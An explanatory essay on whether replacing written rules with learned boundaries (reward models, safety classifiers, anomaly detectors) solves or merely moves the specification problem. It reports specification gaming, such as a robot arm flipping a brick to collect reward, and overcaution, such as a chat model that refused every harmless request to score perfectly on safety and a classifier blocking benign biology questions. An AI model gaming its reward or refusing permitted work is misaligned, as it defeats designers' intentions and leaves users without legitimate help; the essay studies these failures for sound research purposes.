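# Does Replacing Written Rules with Learned Boundaries Solve the Specification Problem or Move It?

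## What is the specification problem, and what is a learned boundary?

In machine learning, the specification problem is the difficulty of getting a system to accept exactly what its designers want it to accept. Designers can write a rule, such as a formula that awards points to a robot, a list of banned words, or a speed limit in code. When they cannot find the right rule, they often collect examples, have someone judge them, and train a component to give the same judgments on new cases. A learned boundary is the dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable that this training produces. Chat services use learned boundaries to block dangerous requests, and developers of language models use them to grade a model's answers during training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists learning the reward as one approach to the specification problem,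 but warns that optimizing what the system has learned can be dangerous.

### Three specifications and a flipped brick

People use "specification" to mean several things that may not match. The *intended specification* is what the designers want the system to do or avoid, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *written rule* is an explicit statement, in words or code, of what the system may do or what earns it a reward. The *effective specification* is the boundary a component actually applies. Nobody can observe all of it, because that would require recording the component's verdict on every possible input. The specification problem is the difficulty of making the effective specification match the intended one.

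In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) similarly distinguish ideal, design and revealed specifications. Their revealed specification is the behavior people observe once a system is in use. The effective specification is wider because it also includes the verdicts on inputs the system hasn't received yet.

A simulated robot arm at DeepMind shows how a gap opens between a written rule and the intention behind it. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wanted the arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The natural written rule was a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for anything else. That rule is close to the intention, but an untrained arm moves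 at random and almost never stacks two bricks by luck, so it has nothing to learn from. The team therefore added smaller rewards for the steps on the way. In the version they published, the arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for the finished stack. The code counted a brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimeters above the table, on the reasoning that only an arm holding the brick could get it there.

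While the team was still designing these rewards, one version computed the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. The designers intended a stack, but the effective specification of their written rule included upside-down bricks, which presumably nobody had thought about. The program applied the rule correctly. The gap was between what the designers took their line of code to mean and the set of brick positions that satisfied it.

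This is an example of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated or learned measure while failing the intention behind it. Krakovna and colleagues also sketch a better rule for the brick, which would require its top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Each condition is easy to write but also easy to overlook until the failure occurs. Popov and colleagues encountered other failures with the same few rewards. In one, the arm learned to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it did not stack at all, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

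They then fixed the training while still using a written rule. They started the practice runs partway through a successful attempt, which let them train the arm on the stacked-or-not reward alone, without the error-prone extras.

### Why designers turned to examples

Often, though, there is no such rule. People can recognize a good summary, a rude remark or a graceful movement without being able to define one, but a program needs a definition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method that uses people's judgments in place of a definition. In its best-known demonstration, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do backflips. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot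 could flip, land upright and repeat. The announcements from the two laboratories behind the work, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) and Leike, Martic and Legg's *Learning through human feedback* (2017), also give a figure of about 900.

The figure is accurate, but the demonstration supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw from it. The researchers judged the backflip themselves, whereas hired contractors gave most of the human feedback on the paper's standard tasks. Although Christiano and colleagues write that it is unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for such behavior, a footnote to OpenAI's announcement contains one. It took two hours to write and rewards backward rotation, with bonuses for height and a few other quantities. It works, though the resulting flip is "a lot less elegant". The backflip is therefore good evidence that examples can be quicker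 than a formula and give a better result, but it doesn't show that writing a formula was infeasible.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the technique into a research agenda. A reward model learns from a user's feedback what the user wants, and an agent learns how to get it by maximizing the model's score. The agenda assumes that machines can learn users' intentions accurately enough. In support, the paper cites image classifiers, which learned to tell cats from dogs without a formal definition of either. The agenda also assumes that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. The paper adds that some intentions may have no precise formal statement, in which case the designer may have to learn the specification from data.

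Leike and colleagues intended reward modeling to be a "one-stop solution" for every problem in which an agent's incentives differ from its user's aims. They support this with a short existence proof. Let H be the set of all histories of behavior that avoid every such problem. If H is not empty, then a function that rewards the agent if and only if its history belongs to H makes an ideal agent stay inside H.

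The proof is correct but settles little, because the same function would make a perfect written rule if anyone could write out H. The proof doesn't show whether a finite number of human judgments leads to that function. The paper doesn't promise success, and it lists the amount of feedback, the model's accuracy in unfamiliar situations and the agent's search for loopholes among the unsolved challenges. It also sets aside the question of whose preferences the feedback should express.

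### Four kinds of learned component

A *reward model* learns from human or AI judgments to score outputs, and its score then serves to train another model. It replaces the hand-written reward formula, and also the person who would otherwise have to grade every attempt. Christiano and colleagues fitted theirs with a rule that resembles the rating system in chess. The model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip and adds these up. Writing R₁ and R₂ for the totals of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

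$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If two clips have equal totals, the model predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will choose either one. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to 73 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 95 percent. Training adjusts the model to fit these predictions to the recorded choices. The researchers also assumed that a person answers at random a tenth of the time, so that a few slips would not distort the fit. With language models, people compare pairs of written answers instead of clips. The known danger is overoptimization, which means pushing a measure so far that performance on the goal it stood for gets worse.

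A *safety classifier* labels text, images or actions as allowed or not allowed. It replaces a moderator who reads each message against a written policy (a text of content or conduct rules), or a cruder list of banned words. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which staff curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples in line with a policy and a model trains on the labels. The classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples share and how they differ from the safe ones. Many different boundaries fit the same finite set of examples, so the labels alone do not determine the result. This is called underdetermination. The labelers can be people or models, and large projects often use both. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, trained a classifier on more than 1.19 million prompts and responses,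 some labeled by people and others by a vote among several Qwen language models. This classifier does receive its policy's categories along with each text, but it learns how to apply them from the labels. If a classifier outputs a score, someone must also choose a threshold, the score above which the component acts, for example by blocking a message.

An *anomaly detector* flags inputs or internal states that differ from a reference set its designers take as normal, so they don't need to list the dangers or collect examples of bad behavior. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the standard definition of anomalies as all observations x for which p(x) ≤ τ, where p is the probability density under normal conditions and τ is a threshold. Since nobody knows p for most real data, the detector estimates it from the reference set.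 Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, applied the idea to the internal states of language models. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one kind of name and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained another. Their detectors learned only from easy, correct cases. One detector computed the average and spread of the model's internal activity on those cases, then scored each new prompt by its distance from that average. The detectors worked well on some tasks and poorly on others. Such a design depends on the reference set, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explicitly uses to define "normal".

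A *learned constraint set* is a set of forbidden states or actions, inferred from behavior that is known to be safe. It replaces limits that an engineer would otherwise code by hand, such as a map of no-go zones for a warehouse robot. The engineer instead records many trips by careful drivers. In a common version, an algorithm compares these trips with the fastest possible ones and looks for places the drivers avoided even though going there would have saved time. If no driver ever takes a shortcut past the loading dock, the shortcut is probably forbidden. The method is related to learning from demonstrations, in which a machine imitates what people do. Rudner and Toner note that learning from demonstrations is limited to what humans are able to demonstrate.

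### A camera at the park gate

Suppose a town puts up a sign that reads "No vehicles in the park", an old example from legal philosophy. It also installs a camera at the gate, with software that must flag violations. The council's intended specification is something like a park where people can walk and children can play without traffic, though no councillor has spelled this out and two might well do so differently. The written rule is the sign. The effective specification is everything the software would flag if it passed the camera. That surely includes a delivery van, and it may include an ambulance, a bicycle or a mobility scooter.

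A programmer could write the test by hand, for example by flagging anything with wheels and an engine. Or the town could have software learn the boundary from examples. Clerks could label a few thousand pictures as violation or no violation to train a safety classifier. An anomaly detector could learn from an ordinary month of camera footage and flag whatever looks different. Software could track the routes of groundskeepers who know the rules and infer where nobody should drive. If the town had a patrol robot, residents could compare pairs of its patrols, and a reward model trained on their choices could be used to improve the robot's behavior. The words on the sign affect these methods only through the people who supply the examples, if at all.

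### Solved, reduced, moved or hidden

What a learned boundary does to the specification problem can be any of four things:

- The problem is *solved* if the component's verdicts match the intention wherever the component is used.
- It is *reduced* if mismatches become fewer or less costly.
- It is *moved* if the same undecided questions must be decided at another stage.
- It is *hidden* if the questions are decided but nobody can read the decision.

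To solve the specification problem, a component must give correct verdicts wherever it is used, including in conditions its training did not cover. A camera trained on summer footage will also be used in winter, when there are snow and sledges, and the town may install a copy at a gate beside a hospital. Such differences between the cases a component trained on and those it handles in use are called distribution shift. Correct verdicts can't quite prove that the problem is solved, however many there are, because one clearly wrong verdict would show that it is not. Whether the problem has been reduced should be judged against the written rule that the component replaced, including that rule's errors. A component may also make fewer mistakes but more serious ones, as when a camera stops flagging pushchairs but starts flagging ambulances.

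Several of these outcomes can hold at once, because "solved" and "reduced" describe the verdicts, whereas "moved" and "hidden" describe what happened to the decisions. If the trained camera makes half as many mistakes as the programmer's test, and its mistakes are no more serious, the town has reduced its problem. If the council never settled whether bicycles count, and a clerk settled it while labeling pictures, the town has also moved the problem. If the only way to find out how the camera treats mobility scooters is to test it with one, part of the problem is hidden as well. Even a camera that was always right might depend on decisions that a clerk made well but no one could look up.

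## Which decisions does a learned boundary still need, and who makes them?

By labeling pictures, a clerk settled whether the park camera flags bicycles. Other people settle other questions before the camera flags anyone, and many of them wouldn't describe their work as rule-making. An engineer picks the pictures, a researcher words the question on the clerk's screen, and someone chooses the score at which the alarm sounds. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe such a chain behind OpenAI's classifier for hate speech, harassment and other unwanted content. Its links include the list of categories, the labeling instructions, checks on data quality and a search for rare cases. For the park, the chain might look like this:

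| Stage | What someone has to settle | Who usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the camera is there to prevent danger, noise or both | The organization that commissions or builds it |
| Cases | Whether the pictures include snow, ambulances and mobility scooters | Engineers who gather the data |
| Question | "Does it have an engine?" or "Does it break the rule?" | Researchers who design the labeling task |
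| Instructions | What to do about a child's electric toy car | Researchers and policy staff, or the labeler if the text is silent |
| Votes | What to record when clerks disagree | Engineers |
| Mix | How many harmless pictures to include for each violation | Engineers |
| Error costs | How many false alarms are as bad as one missed van | The developer's staff, often without writing a number down |
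| Threshold | The score that triggers a flag | Engineers, or the customer who installs the camera |
| Response | Whether a flag leads to a fine, a warning or a closer look | Managers of the product |

### Scope and cases

The policy behind Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team's classifier, has eight categories of harmful content and a ninth for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some categories are fairly concrete, such as leaked passwords, but others leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. "Unethical acts" covers insults and stereotypes, and "politically sensitive topics" covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions and historical events, so someone must decide which statements about a government are false. Technical papers rarely explain how a developer should arrive at such a list. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, an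 OpenAI paper, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and produced a policy, and treat the details of that process as out of scope.

The choice of cases then narrows or widens the policy in practice. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team had language models write many of the prompts from lists of keywords, such as "TNT" and "black powder" for explosives. The team also paired dangerous prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. This works for the pairs someone thinks of. Mu and colleagues test their chat models with questions like how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a program. A developer who never includes such a question may get a classifier that flags harmless uses of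 "kill".

The source of the examples matters too. Well-behaved chat models seldom write anything unsafe, so the Qwen Team got unsafe answers from base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants. Nearly half of the data is in Chinese or English, and the team used machine translation to extend its material to 15 more languages. Translation can't add an insult that exists only in one of those 15 languages. The engineers who made these choices were presumably thinking about coverage and cost, but they were also deciding which parts of the policy the classifier could learn.

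### Asking for facts or for violations

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that when an apartment building bans large dogs, it makes a considerable difference whether a labeler answers "Is this dog large?" or "Does this dog break the rule?"

They wrote four fictional codes, using real ones as models. Each banned three features:

- The dress code banned high skin exposure, clothes with text or graphics, and short shorts or skirts.
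- The school meal policy banned high sugar content, a significant amount of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruits and vegetables.
- The pet code banned dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive in appearance.
- The forum guidelines banned negative comments about sensitive personal characteristics, threats and obscene language.

For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people labeled each item in each version of the task. The 3,373 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the factual version, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule, counting a violation if a person had said any feature was present. In the rule version, people read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that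 justified their answer. Nobody did both versions for the same code.

The factual version produced more violations under all four codes, although the two versions should logically give the same results. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was up to 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and pets. The two versions gave significantly different results for 3.5 percent of the comments and 37.8 percent of the meals. Among meals that the factual labelers disagreed about, the figure was 63 percent. People who had the rule in mind were less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. For example, they were less likely to describe the same dog as "large."

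To test whether the labels differed only because people who saw the rule knew more about the situation, the researchers gave a third group the context, for example that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome", but still asked them only factual questions. This group's labels also differed significantly from those of the people who judged violations. The researchers also found, on smaller samples, that it made no significant difference whether people gave the verdict before or after the reasons, or whether the question was about compliance or violation.

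The researchers also trained standard image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, treating the judgments of people who had seen the rule as correct. In all four domains, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms. In a preliminary analysis of the forum comments, the rates at which the two kinds of model predicted violations differed by 13.5 percentage points for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 points for comments that mentioned women. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For the comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one raised accuracy by 2.1 percent, while keeping the small one and replacing its factual labels with the other set raised it by 5.5 percent, although results in this domain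 varied a lot between training runs.

The effect sizes would probably be different for ordinary photographs and posts. The researchers deliberately picked items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so their collection had more borderline cases than a real camera or forum would produce. But the effect went in the same direction in every comparison they made.

The reason is less clear. In Zewe's *Study*, an MIT News article about the experiment, Balagopalan says that the team didn't explicitly test it, but that judgments about rules are generally more lenient. The paper suggests that people give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation may harm someone, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. If that is right, labelers are already weighing the harm of errors before an engineer chooses a threshold. An engineer who later raises the threshold to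 spare innocent people may be repeating an allowance the labelers already made.

A developer can also make this decision without noticing, by reusing labels that someone else collected for another purpose. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that this is standard practice, but they can name only a few examples because developers disclose so little about how they obtain their labels.

### Where the instructions are silent

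When Mu and colleagues were training a chat model to refuse dangerous requests, some labelers working from vague instructions ranked answers to messages about self-harm higher if they gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users in other regions. The researchers write that labelers may have to fall back on their personal biases when instructions are underspecified.

A different omission ruined a training run. The labelers knew the policy and had worked under similar instructions for several months. They collected four possible answers to each request and rated them from 1 to 7, and a reward model learned from the ratings. The instructions called for a diverse set of answers but didn't specify how often the set for a harmless request should include a needless refusal, which would get a low rating. Only a third of the harmless requests had one, so the data contained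 three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The chat model trained on its scores then refused every harmless request in the evaluation and got a perfect safety score.

Every rating in that data could have been correct. The missing instruction was about the collection as a whole, and safety examples made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training data. The researchers fixed the data by adding refusals from a list of about 50 to the sets for harmless requests, then retrained the model.

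They also built an alternative that spells out more of the specification. In their method, rule-based rewards, researchers break the policy into small propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability that each is true of a given answer. Rules state which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request. For a request x and an answer y, the total reward is

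$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where R_help is the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the features φᵢ include the estimated probabilities, and the weights wᵢ come from fitting the total to the ranking that the rules prescribe. People labeled only 518 answers for this method, to tune the questions put to the grading model. In an evaluation by members of the research team, who didn't know which model had written which answer, the resulting chat model avoided unsafe content in 97.3 percent of its answers and avoided refusing 97.0 percent of the harmless requests. The model trained on the repaired human ratings scored 100 percent and 84.7 percent.

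Instructions can also fail because they lack examples. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a route planned by self-driving software added any threat, including possible future ones, compared with the route an expert driver took in the same scene. Five people, including three researchers on the project, labeled 151 difficult scenes. Only one of the three researchers knew the labeling logic, the full list of threats and how the team would use the labels. The other two at first gave noisier labels, much like those of the two outsiders, especially in ambiguous scenes that called for a strict worst-case judgment.

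The gap shrank substantially once the team added more worked examples to the guidance, showing how to compare the routes, when a plausible future risk counts as a threat, and when to abstain. The three researchers then reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team had no time to train the outsiders in the same way, and it notes that they also had trouble picturing a car's motion from lines drawn over a photograph, so vague instructions don't explain all of the noise. Still, the labelers evidently learned from the examples what they had not learned from the original text, which was where the project's designers wanted the line. Their agreement doesn't show that the designers' line is the right one.

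### Votes, costs and thresholds

Suppose that 20 clerks look at a picture of a mobility scooter and 6 of them call it a violation. An engineer who goes by the majority records "allowed", and the software never learns that the case was close. Another engineer might record a violation whenever anyone objects. A third might keep all 20 votes, which would train the software to give such pictures a score of about 0.3. Balagopalan and colleagues kept the individual votes, partly to avoid committing to a cutoff before training. Sun and colleagues at one point left out the scenes that their labelers disagreed about, and the accuracy of one of their models rose from 72 to 100 percent. That is good evidence that the model had learned the clear cases, but the filter removed the ones the specification had left open. (How often labelers disagree, and what majority voting does to minority views, comes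 up later.)

A score of 0.3 doesn't yet say whether the camera should flag the scooter. Let p be the estimated probability of a violation, C_miss the cost of missing a vehicle and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Letting the picture pass costs p × C_miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_false. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

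If the council thinks a missed vehicle is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1+9) = 0.1, and the camera flags the scooter. If it thinks the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the scooter passes, even though the labels and the trained software are the same. Anyone who thinks a miss is more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as bad as a false alarm should want the scooter flagged.

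The formula assumes that scores work as probabilities, so that about three in ten pictures scored 0.3 are violations. It also treats all false alarms as equally bad, although turning away a disabled visitor is surely worse than stopping a cyclist for a moment. Finally, it treats a score of 0.3 as uncertainty about a fact. That makes sense if the picture is blurred. But if everyone can see that it shows a mobility scooter, the score reflects the clerks' disagreement about the rule, which a sharper camera would not resolve.

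An engineer can change the verdict by changing the mix of examples, even if the threshold stays the same. In the park data, 6 votes for a violation and 14 against gave the scooter its score of 0.3. If the engineer includes every harmless label four times, perhaps because most visitors are harmless, the votes become 6 to 56 and the score falls to just under 0.1. The scooter then passes even at the strict threshold. The Qwen Team noticed the same effect in preliminary experiments. When it doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from an even mix, its classifier moved some borderline cases from unsafe to safe.

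The team used this to train a strict and a loose model on different mixes, and labeled an example "controversial" if the two models disagreed. According to the report, the strict model got the extra safe examples, but this contradicts the experiment, so one of the two descriptions is presumably a mistake. The customer then chooses whether to treat controversial cases as unsafe or safe. On a scale where 100 means no misses and no false alarms, the largest version scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on one public test of prompts, but 68.9 and 82.8 on another. The two tests evidently use different boundaries between safe and unsafe. The published average of 90.0 uses whichever mode does better on each test. Based on the report's figures, a customer who had to stay in one mode would average about 86 with either.

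Error weights can also be easy to misread. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks at 2, and they chose thresholds by minimizing a weighted error of this kind. The weights apply to error rates, so they don't make one false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as bad as one missed attack. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 blocked requests, while ten points of missed attacks is 10 attacks. The weights count these as equally bad, so one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. With a different share of attacks, the same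 weights would imply a different trade-off.

Even the comparison between Mu and colleagues' two chat models depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than a needless refusal. Their summary score weights safety and helpfulness equally, and by that measure the model trained with rule-based rewards wins by 97.1 to 91.7. Taking the percentages at face value, however, anyone who considers an unsafe answer more than about four and a half times as bad as a needless refusal should prefer the model trained on human ratings, because it gave no unsafe answers.

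### Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that check for risky requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system passed certain requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A weaker answer is usually better for the user than a refusal, so a developer who chooses this response can accept more false alarms when setting the threshold.

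*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained of harmless requests setting off the safeguards, sometimes in the middle of a task. In its August 7 post, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

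The August update reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic says it changed both the classifier's scope and its training data. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for which content it should catch, and added detailed exemptions for harmless uses. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. The post doesn't mention a new threshold. Its diagram shows the boundary moving toward more dangerous content, but Anthropic attributes this to the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from ambiguous ones.

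The 85 percent refers to fallbacks in Anthropic's own testing, and a fallback isn't necessarily an error. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and ambiguous research requests, but it doesn't report the miss rate before or after the change. The figure is therefore strong evidence that users encounter fewer blocks, but weaker evidence that the boundary is better overall.

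Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now Claude Opus 5. A vaccine researcher who asks how to grow a virus gets this weaker model because Anthropic restricts such work whatever its purpose. Someone with a question about a blood test may also be sent to it, either because the classifier made a mistake or because the question fell within what Anthropic calls a safety margin, where the classifier blocks content that is very likely benign. Both users would see the same fallback, so only Anthropic can tell a deliberate restriction from an error. The affected users have taken part in the decision mainly through complaints.

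### When moving a decision is an improvement

A defender of learned boundaries can accept all of this and still prefer them, because labeling a case is often easier than stating a rule. Sun and colleagues' labelers needed about five seconds per scene and could label all 151 in less than 20 minutes, even though they had to imagine what might go wrong in traffic. Moving a decision from someone who has to foresee every case to someone who has one case in front of them may well be an improvement.

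Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment supports this reply, despite its warning about labels. The harsher verdicts came from collecting facts and mechanically applying a written rule to them. People who judged violations directly were more lenient in a way that nobody had written down, and a model could learn some of that leniency from their labels. They conclude that judging violations is holistic and doesn't split neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. They note that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting their factual findings, and that US Supreme Court justices vote before one of them writes up the reasons. But the experiment treats the labelers' judgments as correct, so it can't show whether a school or a landlord would have wanted that leniency.

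Mu and colleagues found that explicit propositions worked well for refusals, where a reader can easily check for an apology or a judgmental tone, but they expect the method to be harder to apply to qualities such as how good an essay is. They suggest leaving those qualities to human ratings and using rules for the rest. They also found rules easier to revise, because a better question for the grading model takes effect on all the data at once, whereas a change in labeling instructions may force a team to discard ratings and collect new ones.

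Whether the move is a gain also depends on who ends up making the decision. The clerk can recognize a pushchair in an odd picture, but the council should decide whether disabled visitors may ride their scooters through the park. A quick answer from the clerk is no advantage if the councillors never learn that someone asked.

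## Can examples pin down a boundary better than a written rule can?

Even if the clerks agree on every picture of the park and the council would endorse every label, the camera's software could still learn the wrong boundary, because correct labels settle only the cases that someone labeled.

Suppose everything the clerks marked as a violation had a motor and weighed more than 50 kilograms without its rider, like a van or a motorcycle. Everything they allowed was light and had no motor, like a bicycle or a pushchair. "Has a motor" and "is heavy" both fit all of these labels, but they disagree about a 15-kilogram electric scooter and about a horse.

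| Boundary | Vans, motorcycles | Bicycles, pushchairs | Electric scooter | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an engine | Flag | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Is heavy | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Has an engine and is heavy | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Has an engine or is heavy | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag |

All four boundaries get a perfect score on the clerks' pictures, but on the two newcomers they produce every possible combination of verdicts.

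### What the labels leave open

Written out as an argument, underdetermination has five premises:

1. A training set contains a finite number of labels.
2. More than one boundary fits all of them.
3. Some of those boundaries disagree about cases that nobody labeled.
4. The labels can't choose between boundaries that fit them equally well, so something else in the training does.
5. Nobody chose that something else with the intended specification in mind.

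If all five are true, part of the effective specification comes from a source that has nothing to do with what the designers want.

The first three premises are hard to deny. Ten unlabeled pictures can be flagged or passed in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and the clerks' labels rule out none of them. The "something else" in the fourth premise includes the network's structure, its random starting numbers and the order of the training pictures. Together these make a learner favor some boundaries over others, a tendency researchers call its inductive bias. For instance, software that classifies by appearance might rely more on size than on engines, because a scooter's motor is often hidden in the wheel.

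The fifth premise is the weakest. Engineers prefer methods that have given sensible results on new cases before, so the inductive bias isn't wholly accidental. Most of the 1,024 possibilities are also silly, and no learner in use would pick them. A learned boundary may therefore still be right, but the argument shows that the labels can't be the whole reason.

The council could add a picture of the scooter, labeled as a violation. That would eliminate two of the four boundaries and leave two that classify the horse differently. Someone would then have to think of the horse, which takes the same kind of foresight that people lack when they write rules. Examples do have one advantage here, because the camera can record whatever turns up at the gate, and the council doesn't have to imagine a horse if it can wait for one to appear.

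### Green, grue and simplicity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic version of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In his example, a thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

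Goodman argued that whether grue seems needlessly complicated depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Let "bleen" be the reverse of grue, with blue before the date and green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word that needs a date in its definition. Goodman's solution was that people rightly extend the words they have a long record of using successfully, such as "green". A learner without that human history could generalize differently from the same examples.

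Still, a preference for simple explanations works well in much of machine learning, so one might hope that it also reveals what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it does not. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The result is the person's behavior π:

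$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer can see π but has to work out both p and R. Any R at all will fit, given a planner that ignores it and always produces π. More troublingly, the exact opposite of the true reward fits too. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose a groundskeeper always drives around the flower beds. The groundskeeper may be competent and want to spare the flowers, or may want to crush them but be so perfectly irrational that they do the reverse every time. Both descriptions predict the same driving in every park, so further observation can't separate them. Simplicity can't either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the description, and the perverse version needs only a couple more minus signs. Some useless descriptions are probably shorter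 than the true one, such as a groundskeeper who wants nothing and just happens to drive that way.

The result about the opposite reward holds for any programming language that can express such simple operations briefly. The claim that the true description is longer than the useless ones is a conjecture, which the paper supports with evidence that human biases are intricate. The paper also points out that people can judge one another's wishes and often agree. It infers that people must share "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply, meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and how rational they are.

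Reward models contain assumptions of this kind. The formula that Christiano and colleagues fitted to the backflip comparisons says that people tend to pick the clip with the higher total. If one reversed the sign of every reward and assumed that people tend to pick the *lower* total, the formula would fit the same 900 choices exactly as well. Nobody takes this possibility seriously, because it is safe to assume that someone who prefers a clip thinks it shows a better backflip. But the assumption came from the designers and not from the data. Where people make the same mistake again and again, say by preferring long answers to correct ones, it leads the reward model to treat the mistake as a wish. (Demonstrations of safe behavior leave a similar ambiguity about which constraint the demonstrator was obeying.)

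### Same score, different boundary

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether the problem illustrated by grue emeralds and perverse groundskeepers occurs in practice. They trained the same model many times on the same data, changing little more than the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting values, among other things. They confirmed that the trained copies scored about equally on an ordinary test, then ran stress tests on them, using inputs designed to reveal how a model reaches its answers.

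This design separates two causes of failure. One is misleading data. The researchers mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots, and any copy trained on those pictures would tend to have the same fault. The other is data that does not settle where the boundary lies, in which case the copies should fail in different ways.

The copies did differ, in some cases by a lot:

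| Task and number of copies | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photos, standard model (50) | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photos: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Naming objects in photos, larger model (30) | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photos with altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
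| Rating how similar two sentences are (100) | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender statistics for jobs: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to (100) | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with gender statistics for jobs: 0.26 to 0.51 |

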